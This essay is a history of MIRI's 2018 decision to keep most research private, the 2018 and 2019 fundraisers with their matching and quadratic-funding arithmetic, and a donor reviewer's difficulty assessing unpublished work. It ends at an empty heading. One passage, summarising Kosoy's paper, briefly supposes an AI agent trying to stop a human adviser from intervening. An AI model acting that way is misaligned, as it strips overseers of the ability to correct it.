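# MIRI's 2018 and 2019 fundraisers, and how donors judged research they could not read

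## What was MIRI, and why did it stop publishing most of its research?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, especially ones smarter than people, pursue the goals their builders intend. In 2018 Nate Soares was its executive director, and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was its best-known researcher. MIRI depended on gifts from individuals and on grants, including a three-year grant worth $1.25 million a year from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker. It ran a public fundraiser towards the end of each year.

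For several years, most of MIRI's research was in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an agent that is part of its world should reason and make decisions. Textbook models usually place the agent outside the world it acts on. But a real AI system is smaller than its environment, has to reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against each other. This work produced logical induction, a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. MIRI published most of its agent foundations work.

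The new research directions, which MIRI took up around 2017, involved much more programming. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (MIRI, 2018) described only their themes. One was to find new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent by design, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains modern machine learning systems through repeated small corrections. Another was to turn deeper alignment problems into working code than anyone had before. The post carries Soares's byline, though several staff wrote it. He warned that the new methods would not be able to classify images of cats any time soon.

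Soares regarded both programmes as deconfusion, MIRI's word for research that aims to make a problem clear enough to state precisely. His example was infinity. At ten he could not think about it "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. He could by the age of twenty because he had learned better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. MIRI hoped to clarify words like "optimisation" and "alignment" in the same way.

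The new directions called for software engineers, and the 2017 fundraiser was meant to pay for them. MIRI (2017) planned to hire about ten research staff over two years and expected its budget to rise from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. It based its fundraising targets on runway, the length of time its reserves would cover planned spending. MIRI wanted a year and a half of runway at the start of 2019 but expected to have nine months under its main growth plan. Another nine months at the 2019 budget would cost about $2.6 million. MIRI assumed a third of its donations before 2019 would arrive during the fundraiser, and a third of $2.6 million is close to its middle target of $850,000. The highest target, for faster hiring, was $1.25 million.

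Donors gave twice that, and the final count in MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) was $2,504,625 from 358 donors. MIRI reported that nearly a third of the money was a single gift of cryptocurrency worth $763,970 from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum. MIRI's *January 2018 newsletter* (2018) lists two bitcoin investors and three poker players among the other large donors. Cryptocurrency made up 42 per cent of what MIRI received in 2017, a year that ended with cryptocurrency prices near a high. The windfall has some bearing on MIRI's secrecy, because Soares later gave easier funding as one of the things that made secrecy workable.

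### The policy and Soares's reasons

On 22 November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research was now "nondisclosed-by-default". It wrote that "most results discovered within MIRI will remain internal-only" unless there was an explicit decision to release them, usually based on "a specific anticipated safety upside". This reversed the normal scientific practice of publishing results unless there is a reason to withhold them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) presented the policy as the most extreme reaction so far to worries about openness in potentially dangerous research.

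MIRI was already withholding some of its research before the 2018 post. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Soares said that the exploratory work would stay out of public view at least through late 2017, and according to *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI had been withholding more of its results since early 2017. The 2018 post made the practice general and explained it. Soares added that he was describing his own thinking about the decision, not offering an argument that should persuade every rational person.

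MIRI stopped publishing most of its research partly to work faster. Soares considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, a likely cause of existential catastrophe, and he did not know how much time was left. He also expected deconfusion to be serial work, in which some confusions cannot be resolved until others have been. Writing explanations, or justifying their intuitions to a wide audience, took his researchers' time away from the problem, and plenty of other people were already doing outreach.

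Soares thought outsiders would lose little if MIRI kept most of its research private. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages of laboratory notes with his intuitions about electromagnetism, and most scientists could safely skip them and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations. Soares considered MIRI's results at that point comparable, at best, to Faraday's notes. Machine learning researchers did not use logical induction, and MIRI had not intended them to. Soares also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why MIRI had written them.

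He also cited focus, though he did not count it as a major consideration on its own. He pointed to scientists who did early work in isolation and start-up founders who build in secret, and said that people spend a lot of attention wondering how their research will look to others.

Soares also worried about infohazards, which are true information whose spread could cause harm. His particular concern was that an alignment insight could also make AI more capable. He used two pieces of mathematics to show how differently such insights could turn out.

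Interval arithmetic computes with a lower and an upper bound in place of a single number. For example, if a quantity is between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root is between 1.974 and 2.025. The only benefit is that the user learns how large the error can be. The calculation does not get faster, so discovering interval arithmetic would not risk speeding up the matrix multiplications on which machine learning depends. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights were of this sort, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

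Probability theory, by contrast, helped lead researchers to machine learning, and they still think about their algorithms in terms of probability and statistics. This is true even though the theory alone doesn't let anyone classify pictures of cats, and an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. A successful theory of alignable optimisation might contribute to AI capabilities in a similarly indirect way. Soares saw no good way to tell in advance which kind of insight he had, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time. He granted that this was less of a worry if AGI was near, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence how others built it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timing, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

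This argument is in some tension with the one about Faraday, since the same results are supposed to be too raw to help anybody and too risky to show. The two are consistent only if an idea that is useless to an engineer in 2018 can lead to something powerful five or ten years later, which Soares believed. That belief is hard to test, especially for someone who cannot see the ideas.

Soares's remaining reason was that MIRI researchers, himself included, reported shying away from ideas when they had not had time to think through the consequences for AI capabilities. They said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely in closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a slow and irritating process. Under the new policy, a researcher could share an idea with a colleague first and leave the question of safety until someone wanted to make the idea public.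 Soares considered this a benefit even when the fear turned out to be silly. His evidence was what researchers said about their own thinking, and he did not compare the work produced in closed and open settings.

Only the capabilities worry and the flinching relate to danger. Haste, focus and the low value of rough notes would be equally good reasons to keep quiet about work that was harmless or making no progress. So an outsider had no reason to take MIRI's silence as a sign that it had found something important.

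### Costs and first reactions

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would have a harder time attracting and assessing new researchers. It would do less to speed up other people's work, and it would get less useful criticism from visitors and remote scholars. Secrecy would also bring social friction and overhead. Fundraising would get harder because donors would struggle to tell whether the work deserved support. He planned to make up some of the loss in recruiting and was not very worried about doing less to speed up outsiders' work, but he thought MIRI would probably feel the other drawbacks in full. A few researchers elsewhere were pursuing deconfusion themselves, and he wrote that losing them as collaborators on the new directions was a real drawback and that he could offer them little beyond an invitation to get in touch or join.

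Bensinger (2018), in *On MIRI's new research directions*, linked to the post on LessWrong, a forum used by many alignment researchers. Most of the twelve comments were friendly. Ben Pace thought the policy was a sensible way to protect focus but "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field. He accepted it because MIRI had said it was not trying to build a field. Davidmanheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where publicly discussing how to prevent an attack can give attackers ideas.

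The more pointed comments were about the people whom the policy would shut out. Donald Hobson observed that Soares had not considered future trainees. Hobson argued that a student who might join MIRI in five years prepares by reading what MIRI writes, and that even rough notes would be enough for a dedicated reader. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on limited agency, understood the decision but expected it to be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had. None of the commenters asked how donors should judge MIRI from then on.

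### The policy in practice

MIRI still published a good deal of its agent foundations work. Its review of the year featured *Embedded Agency* most prominently. In that work, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski reframed the whole programme as several angles on one difficulty. The review also listed many shorter posts on decision theory and related problems. MIRI made exceptions for individuals as well. Evan Hubinger and MIRI agreed that his research agenda could be public, as he explained in *What I'll be doing at MIRI*.

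The same review reports how MIRI's published work in 2018 compared with predictions by Garrabrant, who led agent foundations. He had predicted progress in five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 modest, and he scored the published work afterwards. Decision theory scored 2 against a predicted 3, work on how an embedded agent models its world scored 1 against 3, and robust delegation, the problem of handing a task to another agent one can trust, scored 1 against 2. The other two areas matched his predictions. MIRI cautioned that the scores were a poor guide to its overall progress because more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected. It then dropped the exercise for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose, so outsiders lost one of the few ways they had to check MIRI's results against its expectations.

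Buck Shlegeris, who divided his time at MIRI about equally between undisclosed technical work and recruitment and outreach, gave an insider's view in *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He was speaking for himself in this November 2019 question thread on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and include many of MIRI's supporters. He thought MIRI lost little by forgoing criticism from people who would never have engaged deeply with its work. He was more concerned that engaged outsiders could no longer help as much, and named Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI who had contributed significantly to MIRI's research. Shlegeris conceded that by engaging less with its critics MIRI was probably making it more likely that it was on entirely the wrong track, but he thought the risk was worth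 taking.

At least one other group also had secrets. Shlegeris described a conversation with a safety researcher at another organisation in which neither could tell the other what they knew from work. One of them compared their situation to two people sliding on ice who have pushed off from each other and can no longer correct each other's course.

The thread gives only weak evidence that the policy hurt recruiting in the way Soares had predicted. Shlegeris had expected about ten engineering hires in the year after the announcement, and MIRI made around five. He attributed the shortfall to a higher technical bar and a slow hiring process, and did not mention secrecy. He said it was unclear whether the policy had affected donations, and was somewhat surprised that more people hadn't stopped giving. He passed on Bensinger's answer that MIRI had really announced the policy in April 2017 and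 had then received significantly more in donations that year. But Bensinger also pointed to the jump in cryptocurrency prices, which makes 2017 a poor test of how donors feel about secrecy.

The 2018 fundraiser opened four days after the strategy post. For recent public work, MIRI (2018) could direct donors to a handful of agent foundations results, which it described as relatively small, and it had so far added two of the ten researchers it had set out to hire. Even full access to the new work might not have settled whether it was valuable, because Soares had written that for the moment its value rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations. He suggested that anyone unexcited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either, which left donors judging the unseen research by MIRI's older, published work. Shlegeris had also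 relied on indirect evidence when he took his job at MIRI. He had no strong model of why the research made sense, and he joined largely because Soares and Yudkowsky impressed him and his skills were a good fit. Donors who had never met Soares or Yudkowsky had less to go on, and MIRI was now asking them to help pay for a larger team while showing them less of what the team did.

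## How much did MIRI ask for in 2018 and 2019, and what did it raise?

When MIRI opened its 2018 fundraiser on 26 November, it already had about a year and a half of reserves at its planned spending for 2019. That was the level it had aimed for in 2017, so by that standard it had little left to raise. This time MIRI (2018) instead tried to raise enough each year to pay for the next. It considered this a good rule of thumb for a fast-growing nonprofit that had healthy reserves and spent most of its money on researchers' salaries.

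### The 2018 targets

MIRI applied the rule to its business-as-usual budget, a forecast of a year's spending without one-off costs such as new offices. It expected this budget to be between $4.4 million and $5.5 million in 2019, with a best guess of $4.8 million. Nearly all the uncertainty was about how many researchers it would hire.

By 25 November, MIRI had raised about $4.3 million in 2018. It set a "mainline" target of another $500,000, which would reach its best guess for its 2019 budget, and a faster-growth target of $1.2 million, which would reach the top of its budget range. Another $100,000 would have reached the bottom of the range, but MIRI thought a target that low would mislead donors about the size of the budget it had in mind.

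MIRI also explained what it might do with a surplus. After the windfall of 2017, it raised its forecast for 2018 spending from $2.8 million to about $3.5 million. The extra money went on workshops for programmers interested in alignment, a bigger internship programme, higher salaries and a better office. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) puts the final figure at just over $3.75 million, including about $300,000 for the new office and $170,000 for nine research interns. MIRI was pleased with how it had used the money but would not promise to do as well with another surplus. Donors could assess all of this without seeing any research, but they could learn from it only whether MIRI could hire people and spend money.

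### The 2018 result and its matching money

The campaign ended on 31 December with $951,817 from 348 donors, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review*. The counter on the campaign page had stopped at $946,981 from 345 donors, probably because MIRI was still processing some gifts. By either count, MIRI easily passed its lower target and missed the higher one.

MIRI's income for 2018 was just over $5.1 million, and the fundraiser brought in less than a fifth of it. One anonymous Ethereum investor in Canada gave $1.02 million that year, more than the fundraiser raised.

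About 37 per cent of the fundraiser total, or roughly $350,000, came from matching, in which a sponsor adds money to a donor's gift. A match is "counterfactual" if the charity would not otherwise have received the sponsor's money, but in many matches the sponsor would have given it anyway. The blogger jefftk (2018) warned in *Facebook Donation Match* that when someone gives a dollar to have it "doubled", the charity often ends up only about a dollar richer.

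The largest match, $229,000, came from Double Up Drive, a campaign run by the poker player Dan Smith and other professionals. One of them, Aaron Merchak, provided $200,000 to match gifts to two organisations, MIRI and Raising for Effective Giving, the latter of which administered the drive. When the drive's money ran out a day early, another player, Martin Crowley, matched the gifts that arrived on the last day. How much of this money MIRI would have received anyway depends on what Merchak and Crowley would have done with matching funds that donors didn't claim.

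Employers added over $62,000 by matching their staff's gifts, and Facebook added $40,072. On Giving Tuesday, an annual day for charitable giving, Facebook offered $7 million in matching funds to charities on a first-come, first-served basis. The money ran out in the sixteenth second. By then eleven MIRI donors had made twenty donations, and one supporter got five of eight donations matched. If MIRI's donors had been slower, the money would clearly have gone to other charities. jefftk pointed out that Facebook was in effect distributing money according to how organised each charity's donors were.

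### The WeTrust match

The remaining match came from WeTrust, a company that ran a donation platform on Ethereum. Eighteen charities took part in its campaign, which ended on Giving Tuesday, and the match each charity received depended heavily on how many people gave to it. MIRI described the campaign as the first use of a funding model that Vitalik Buterin, the largest donor to MIRI's 2017 fundraiser, had proposed with two co-authors.

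The model is a response to the free-rider problem. If a project benefits many people, each of them has a reason to give too little, because each considers only their own share of the benefit. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that a sponsor top up the gifts until the project's total equals the square of the sum of their square roots:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

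Here c₁ to cₙ are the amounts that n donors give. If one person gives $9, the total is $9 and the sponsor adds nothing. If nine people give $1 each, the total is 9², or $81, and the sponsor pays $72 of it. When all the gifts are the same size, the total is the sum of the gifts multiplied by the number of donors.

WeTrust reported 64 gifts to MIRI, worth 147.751 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency). The runner-up, the Lupus Foundation, received 22 gifts worth 23.851 ETH. If every gift came from a different person and the gifts to each charity were equal, MIRI's total under the formula would be 64 × 147.751, or about 9,456 ETH, and the Lupus Foundation's would be 22 × 23.851, or about 525 ETH. The sponsor would owe the difference between these totals and what the donors gave, which is about 9,308 ETH for MIRI and about 501 ETH for the Lupus Foundation.

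WeTrust was never going to pay that much. For a sponsor with a limited budget, Buterin and colleagues suggested paying every project the same fraction of its full top-up, which shrinks the payments but leaves each project's share of the matching money unchanged. MIRI would get 95 per cent of whatever matching money the two charities received between them, compared with 86 per cent under an ordinary match that added the same amount for every ether donated.

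MIRI actually received over 91 per cent of the matching money, and the example only illustrates how it could have received so much. Sixteen other charities were also competing, and a charity's total under the formula is highest when its gifts are equal. If one donor had given 100 of MIRI's 147.751 ETH and the other 63 had split the rest evenly, its total would have been about 4,205 ETH, and its share against the Lupus Foundation would have dropped to 89 per cent.

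WeTrust's exact matching rule is also unclear. The Daily Hodl's *Ethereum-Powered Fundraising Platform Launches Groundbreaking Initiative to Spark Social Change With Crypto* (2018) had described a plain 100 per cent match, up to $100,000, for fourteen organisations that did not include MIRI. By late November supporters were trying to work out how a minimum gift of 0.1 ETH could earn a match of 450 per cent. WeTrust must have paid out far less than $100,000, because MIRI received only a little over $31,000 in ether from the whole campaign. That sum probably includes the donors' own gifts, since the other three matches account for about 35 of the 37 percentage points.

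The forum post *some thoughts on quadratic funding* is sceptical of using this kind of match to attract new donations. With ten equal donors, the sponsor already provides 90 per cent of the money under the full formula. Donors can also exploit it by splitting their gifts. A $2 gift from one person produces $2 in total, but $1 each from two friends produces $4. For MIRI, the sums were small. Its success with WeTrust and Facebook showed that it had many committed supporters willing to follow complicated instructions, but not that its research was good.

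### The 2019 goal and result

For 2019 MIRI set a single goal of $1 million and ran the fundraiser from 2 to 31 December. MIRI (2019) expected to spend between $6.4 million and $7.4 million in 2020, with $6.8 million as its best guess. It was again thinking in terms of runway, and $1 million would let it start 2020 with enough reserves for 1.25 to 1.5 years. When a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked about large grants that might be on the way, MIRI (2019) replied that the goal already took into account every grant it knew of or thought very likely.

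MIRI spent about $6 million in 2019, more than the $4.4 million to $5.5 million it had forecast to donors a year before, though in line with the upper end of internal estimates from early 2019. It had added only eight of the ten research staff it wanted to add over two years, with a ninth due to start in February 2020. The higher spending is a little odd, because MIRI had said that the number of hires accounted for most of the uncertainty in its forecast. One-off costs, which the forecast left out, may partly explain it.

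The appeal contained little about the new research directions that much of this money was paying for. Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected and that he was disappointed by how long he had spent clearing up his own confusions, though he felt less confused each week. He gave the example of realising that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He didn't say what the problems were, so donors couldn't judge whether this was an important step.

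The 2019 fundraiser raised $601,120 from over 259 donors, according to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*. MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one, and it had many more of them than before, possibly because of new privacy laws. The apparent fall from 348 donors is therefore not a reliable measure of how many people stopped giving.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | $625,000; $850,000; $1.25m | $500,000; $1.2m | $1m |
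| Raised in the fundraiser | $2,504,625 | $951,817 | $601,120 |
| Donors | 358 | 348 | over 259 |
| Matching money | $300,000, plus employers' | about $350,000 | $45,915, plus employers' |
| Spending in the year | just under $2.1m | just over $3.75m | about $6m |
| Best guess for the next year's spending | $2.8m | $4.8m | $6.8m |

Missing the goal did MIRI little immediate harm. It started 2020 with enough reserves to last 1.2 to 1.4 years, and the $399,000 it failed to raise would have paid for about three weeks of spending at $6.8 million a year. MIRI said it could go ahead with most of its growth plans, and in May 2020 it announced a grant of $7.7 million over two years, its largest up to then.

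### MIRI's explanations for the shortfall

MIRI listed eight possible reasons for the disappointing result, including its own secrecy, and said it did not know how much each had mattered. Several donors had told Colm Ó Riain, who ran its fundraising, that they disagreed with the nondisclosed-by-default policy, or that they could no longer compare MIRI with other charities because it published so little. MIRI added that a prominent review of alignment research had raised the same problems. These conversations are good evidence that secrecy cost MIRI some money, but Ó Riain did not report how many donors held back or what they would otherwise have given.

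Matching offers had also become scarcer. By MIRI's count, it had three counterfactual matching opportunities in 2018 and only one, Facebook's, in 2019. MIRI's *Giving Tuesday 2019* (2019) advised supporters to synchronise their clocks and open several browser windows to try to reach the new limit of $100,000 per charity. Facebook matched $45,915 of the $77,325 they gave, slightly more than the year before.

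The loss of the other matches accounts for most of the drop from 2018. Excluding matching money, donors gave about $600,000 in 2018. In 2019 they gave about $555,000 if employers matched nothing that year, or about $493,000 if employers matched as much as in 2018. On these assumptions, donors' own gifts fell by between 7 and 18 per cent, while the fundraiser total fell by 37 per cent. The loss of matches may also explain some of the fall in gifts, since some people give more when they expect a match.

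MIRI also cited cryptocurrency prices, and some donors had said they were waiting for ether to recover. Prices matter a great deal for the drop from 2017 to 2018. Cryptocurrency made up 66 per cent of the 2017 fundraiser, or about $1.65 million, while its holders supplied only about 6 per cent of the 2018 total, or $57,000. That difference is slightly larger than the entire fall in the total, but it left very little cryptocurrency money to lose in 2019. At most, low prices kept large donors from returning. One anonymous investor who had given $1.01 million in ether in 2017 gave about $15.6 million in 2021, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), so secrecy had evidently not put that donor off for good.

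MIRI also pointed to chance, since between one and four large donors strongly affect each fundraiser's total, and many of them give only once or at irregular intervals. In 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000, and only two gifts were above $50,000. A gift the size of Buterin's in 2017 would have taken MIRI well past its goal.

The remaining explanations are plausible but harder to check:

- Changes to US tax law in 2018 led some supporters to change the size and timing of their gifts. The new rules already applied in 2018, so they explain a drop in 2019 only if donors had, for example, combined two years' gifts into one.
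- MIRI had grown so much that some donors may have expected another dollar to achieve less than before. Its spending had almost tripled in two years.
- Some supporters who had taken well-paid jobs in order to donate had left them to work directly on the problems they cared about, partly because of advice from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.
- MIRI had tended to tell donors that money was more useful now than later, so some may have given in 2017 or 2018 what they would otherwise have given in 2019.

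MIRI did not list disappointment with its research, though donors had just read Soares's account of slow progress. A donor willing to accept secrecy could still have decided that MIRI was not making enough progress.

### How much of the shortfall was due to secrecy?

The policy was in force during both fundraisers, so comparing them cannot show how much MIRI would have raised without it. The policy's effect could have grown over the year. In December 2018 donors had only just read the announcement and could still judge MIRI by fairly recent work. A year later they had gone longer without seeing the main results. A growing effect would fit the modest fall in donors' own gifts, but so would a few supporters changing jobs or one large donor skipping a year.

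Comparing 2018 with 2017 does not isolate the policy's effect much better, even though MIRI announced the policy between the two fundraisers. Excluding cryptocurrency, the total rose from about $850,000 to $895,000. But the 2018 figure includes $229,000 from Double Up Drive, while the 2017 figure leaves out the poker players' match because they paid it in cryptocurrency. Without the Double Up money, the total fell by about $186,000. One grant of $100,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in December 2017 could account for more than half of that drop. MIRI was also already withholding some results when the 2017 donors gave.

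The number of contributors fell from 745 in 2017 to 637 in 2018, and the number of new donors fell by 27 per cent. These declines may not reflect the policy, because MIRI announced it nearly eleven months into the year, and the cryptocurrency boom had brought an unusual number of people to MIRI in 2017.

Secrecy probably reduced donations in 2019, since donors told MIRI so, but the totals are too noisy to show by how much. Another fundraiser soon afterwards might have helped to show whether the loss of support was lasting or 2019 was just a bad year. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it did not hold another until 2025, by which time its strategy had changed significantly.

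## How did Larks judge an organisation whose work could not be read?

Some donors had told MIRI that they could no longer compare it with other charities. Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer with a background in institutional investment, publicly described the same difficulty. Larks had reviewed AI safety research for donors every year since 2016, much as GiveWell evaluates global health charities or a securities analyst evaluates companies. In both the 2018 and 2019 reviews, Larks decided not to give to MIRI.

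### The yearly review

Larks read the papers each organisation produced during the year and compared them with its budget to get a rough idea of how much useful research it did for its money. Larks used runway to judge urgency, since an organisation with little in reserve needs a gift sooner. The final weighing was subjective, and Larks admitted failing to reduce it to a science.

Larks concentrated on papers in the reviews partly because outreach is hard to measure. Larks also thought that the field would advance by persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work was the way to persuade them. An interesting problem attracts new researchers, and solving it brings the field prestige, which attracts more, but neither happens if the result is kept secret.

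MIRI had done well under this method when it published its research. In the first review, *2017 AI risk literature review and charity*, Larks asked whether AI researchers unconcerned with safety would probably have written a paper anyway. For MIRI's mathematics the answer was usually no, and Larks considered the work very hard to replace.

Larks distrusted judging an organisation by its people instead of its papers. Many funders in the San Francisco Bay Area looked for someone clever who understood the problem, and Larks worried that this favoured persuasive talkers and the funders' own friends. Larks thought that people with close knowledge should fund a new organisation, and that less expert donors could take over once it had a record they could check, much as a start-up eventually sells shares to the public. MIRI was eighteen years old in 2018, but its work was becoming harder for those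 donors to check.

The method penalises an organisation that withholds results, because it counts all of the organisation's spending but only its published work. Suppose two groups each spend $5 million and make ten equally good discoveries. If one publishes all ten and the other publishes two, the second looks a fifth as productive. Larks had faced a milder version of this problem in 2017, when MIRI listed posts on its research forum among its major achievements. Larks would not credit the posts until MIRI had turned them into papers, and warned that MIRI's work might become "increasingly illegible from the outside".

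Larks had been a summer fellow at MIRI when it was still called the Singularity Institute, had friends on its staff and had donated to it for many years. MIRI saw a draft of the 2018 review's section on MIRI and, according to Larks, was very generous with its time. Any bias from these ties probably favoured MIRI.

### Paying for secrets

Larks accepted that some safety research could be an infohazard and should be kept secret. But if donors funded anyone who claimed to have important secrets, charlatans could take advantage of them, and if they refused, they would reward researchers for revealing dangerous ideas. Larks thought MIRI was the sort of organisation that might need extreme secrecy. If saving the world required secret research, Larks reasoned, somebody had to do it, and it was not clear that anyone else would be much better.

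But MIRI could be silent for other reasons. Larks suggested three: "we failed to produce anything publishable", "it is fun to fool ourselves into thinking we have exciting secrets", and "we are doing bad things and don't want to get caught". In 2019 Larks added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, so they probably believed their work was important, but that talented, reclusive teams had often spent years on pointless projects. Larks's point was that a donor could not rule any of this out, not that it was true of MIRI. Larks also knew of a piece of work that MIRI had decided not to publish in 2010. As far as Larks knew, MIRI had never released it and had perhaps forgotten it.

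In a comment on an essay by Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, Larks called secrecy "a great cover for mediocrity" but pointed out that a virtuous person with a real infohazard would have to behave exactly the same way.

A LessWrong commenter who still favoured giving to MIRI thought Larks's three explanations were unlikely, because MIRI had been just as cautious with a good result, taking almost six months to decide whether to release logical induction. The commenter added that Soares had used the undisclosed approach to solve the original version of the tiling agents problem, which is about how an agent can trust the successors it builds. This is a fair answer to anyone who takes silence as a sign of failure, but a weaker answer to Larks, because MIRI had not published the tiling result either and the commenter was taking Soares's word for it.

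Larks also worried that MIRI was making the field look unproductive and unattractive to new researchers by hiding its best work. The commenter found it funny that Larks suspected MIRI of having no good research and then complained that it was hiding its best research. The two worries are compatible. Donors waste their money if the research is bad, and other researchers lose the benefit of reading it if it is good, although MIRI might still be worth funding in that case.

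Larks considered three ways out of the dilemma:

- **Trusted characters.** Donors could pay for secret research by people who keep to strict moral rules that the donors know and trust. Larks did not think MIRI's staff met this standard, and thought the same of many other organisations.
- **Donors with access.** Large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to small ones, or MIRI could decide that it no longer needed small donors. Larks had seen no sign of such an arrangement and joked that, if it existed, MIRI was keeping it secret too.
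- **Staff who would speak up.** Employees might leak news of wrongdoing while protecting infohazards. Larks only raised this as a question. It would not help much with the likelier problem, because researchers who sincerely overrate their own work have no wrongdoing to report.

Relying on donors with access to the research looks like the best of these options, because a qualified reader could judge both whether the research was good and whether MIRI was honest about it. Small donors would still have to trust that reader's judgement and independence.

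### What donors could still read

Larks wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018, with a few exceptions. That was a little harsh, since MIRI had also published many shorter posts on agent foundations. The main exception was *Embedded Agency*, which Larks found very intuitive but mostly familiar to anyone who had worked through MIRI's earlier, less accessible writing. Larks enjoyed *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky's dialogue defending MIRI's indirect approach, but was unsure it would convince outsiders. A year earlier, Larks had written that explaining old ideas is useful but less impressive than inventing new ones. By that standard, none of this made up for the results MIRI was withholding.

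The best public work of 2019 was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. Training an AI system is a search for a model that does well on some objective. The paper considers what happens when that model also searches for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from the one used in training. It calls such a model a mesa-optimiser. One of Larks's examples was evolution, an optimising process that produced humans, who are also optimisers.

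Larks rated the paper excellent. According to MIRI, Garrabrant, one of its authors, considered it about as important as *Embedded Agency* for explaining the main difficulties of alignment. Researchers from OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had helped to write it, so MIRI could take only part of the credit. Larks mistakenly described a mesa-optimiser as a sub-agent of another optimiser. Because the paper had been published, a commenter who worked at MIRI was able to point out that a mesa-optimiser is simply a trained model that carries out a search.

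Larks was less sure about a paper by Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate. Kosoy described a learning algorithm in which a human adviser intervenes to keep the agent from making irreversible mistakes, and proved a limit on how far the agent's performance falls short of the best possible. Larks found the proof hard to follow and noted that the algorithm offers no protection if the agent tries to stop the human from intervening.

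Two academic philosophers had criticised functional decision theory, MIRI's account of rational choice. Larks thought their criticisms were mostly mistaken, but was convinced by their argument that MIRI's researchers had not properly understood the academic work they were attacking. Larks suspected that secrecy had worsened MIRI's isolation from academia. MIRI asked Larks to mention that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper by Soares and Ben Levinstein. The acceptance is good evidence that MIRI could satisfy expert reviewers, but little evidence about the newer research, because MIRI had already presented the paper in 2017.

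Donors could also look at MIRI's workshops for computer scientists, which had led to hires at MIRI and elsewhere. Larks thought the workshops seemed very valuable but had no first-hand experience of them. The logician Arthur Milchior did, and MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported his review of the workshop and MIRI's application process. Such accounts could help donors judge how well MIRI recruited, but not what its recruits discovered.

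### Could Larks have judged MIRI on its public work alone?

One commenter, whose own research MIRI funded, thought evaluators could fairly ignore whatever MIRI kept private but should not disqualify it for having a secrecy policy. The commenter likened the private work to management overhead, which costs money without directly producing a visible benefit.

This argument is right about method. If an organisation's public work justifies its whole budget, a donor does not need to know what else it does. But applying the argument would probably not have changed Larks's decision in 2019. Larks discussed two pieces of research as MIRI's own and six from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an alignment research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. MIRI spent $6 million that year and CHAI $2 million, or $3 million per piece for MIRI and about $330,000 for CHAI.

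MIRI's public work would therefore have had to be about nine times as valuable per piece to match CHAI's. The count is crude, and Larks thought that MIRI's research was unusually hard to replace and that a considerable part of CHAI's was about nearer-term issues. Even so, one excellent paper, which MIRI wrote jointly with other groups, could not easily make up a ninefold difference.

The commenter who favoured giving to MIRI argued instead that donors had lost little through secrecy, because outsiders had hardly checked MIRI's work even when it was public. Most of academia and industry had ignored it. Among the few who engaged, Paul Christiano and the independent researcher Wei Dai had basically said they did not see why it would work. The commenter had found most of MIRI's papers confusing, and supported MIRI because its general outlook seemed sound and its leaders seemed to think clearly.

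Someone replied that the Open Philanthropy Project had evaluated MIRI's work and made a large grant because of the logical induction paper. The commenter agreed, and said this was a reason for MIRI to write up a few clear results over the next few years. Outside checks were rare, but the same paper was also a significant part of why Larks had endorsed MIRI in 2016. The argument works for donors who already trusted MIRI's leaders, but not for those who, like Larks, relied on its results.

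### Soares's report of slow progress

Soares's statement that progress in 2019 had been "slower than expected" was one of the few pieces of information donors had about the secret work. MIRI also quoted him as expecting exciting results "reasonably soon". The appeal added that years often pass between sizeable results in this kind of research, with occasional bursts of rapid progress. That may well be true, but it makes the forecast hard for an outsider to check, since another slow year would be consistent with it.

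Larks gave the admission little weight because Larks thought organisations' claims about their own effectiveness varied mostly with how hard they sold themselves. The commenter who favoured MIRI replied that a cheerful assurance would have been more worrying, and that MIRI's staff cared about saying things that were literally true. Another reader pointed out that Larks had called the admission uninformative, not worrying.

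Larks was right that the admission could not help a donor choose between MIRI and CHAI, because two directors might describe the same kind of year very differently. The admission is more informative about MIRI's progress against its own plans. Soares reported disappointment in a fundraising appeal, where he had good reason to sound upbeat, so the reply succeeds as a defence of his candour. But a candid researcher could still be wrong about the value of the research, and donors could not check that value themselves.

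### Where Larks gave instead

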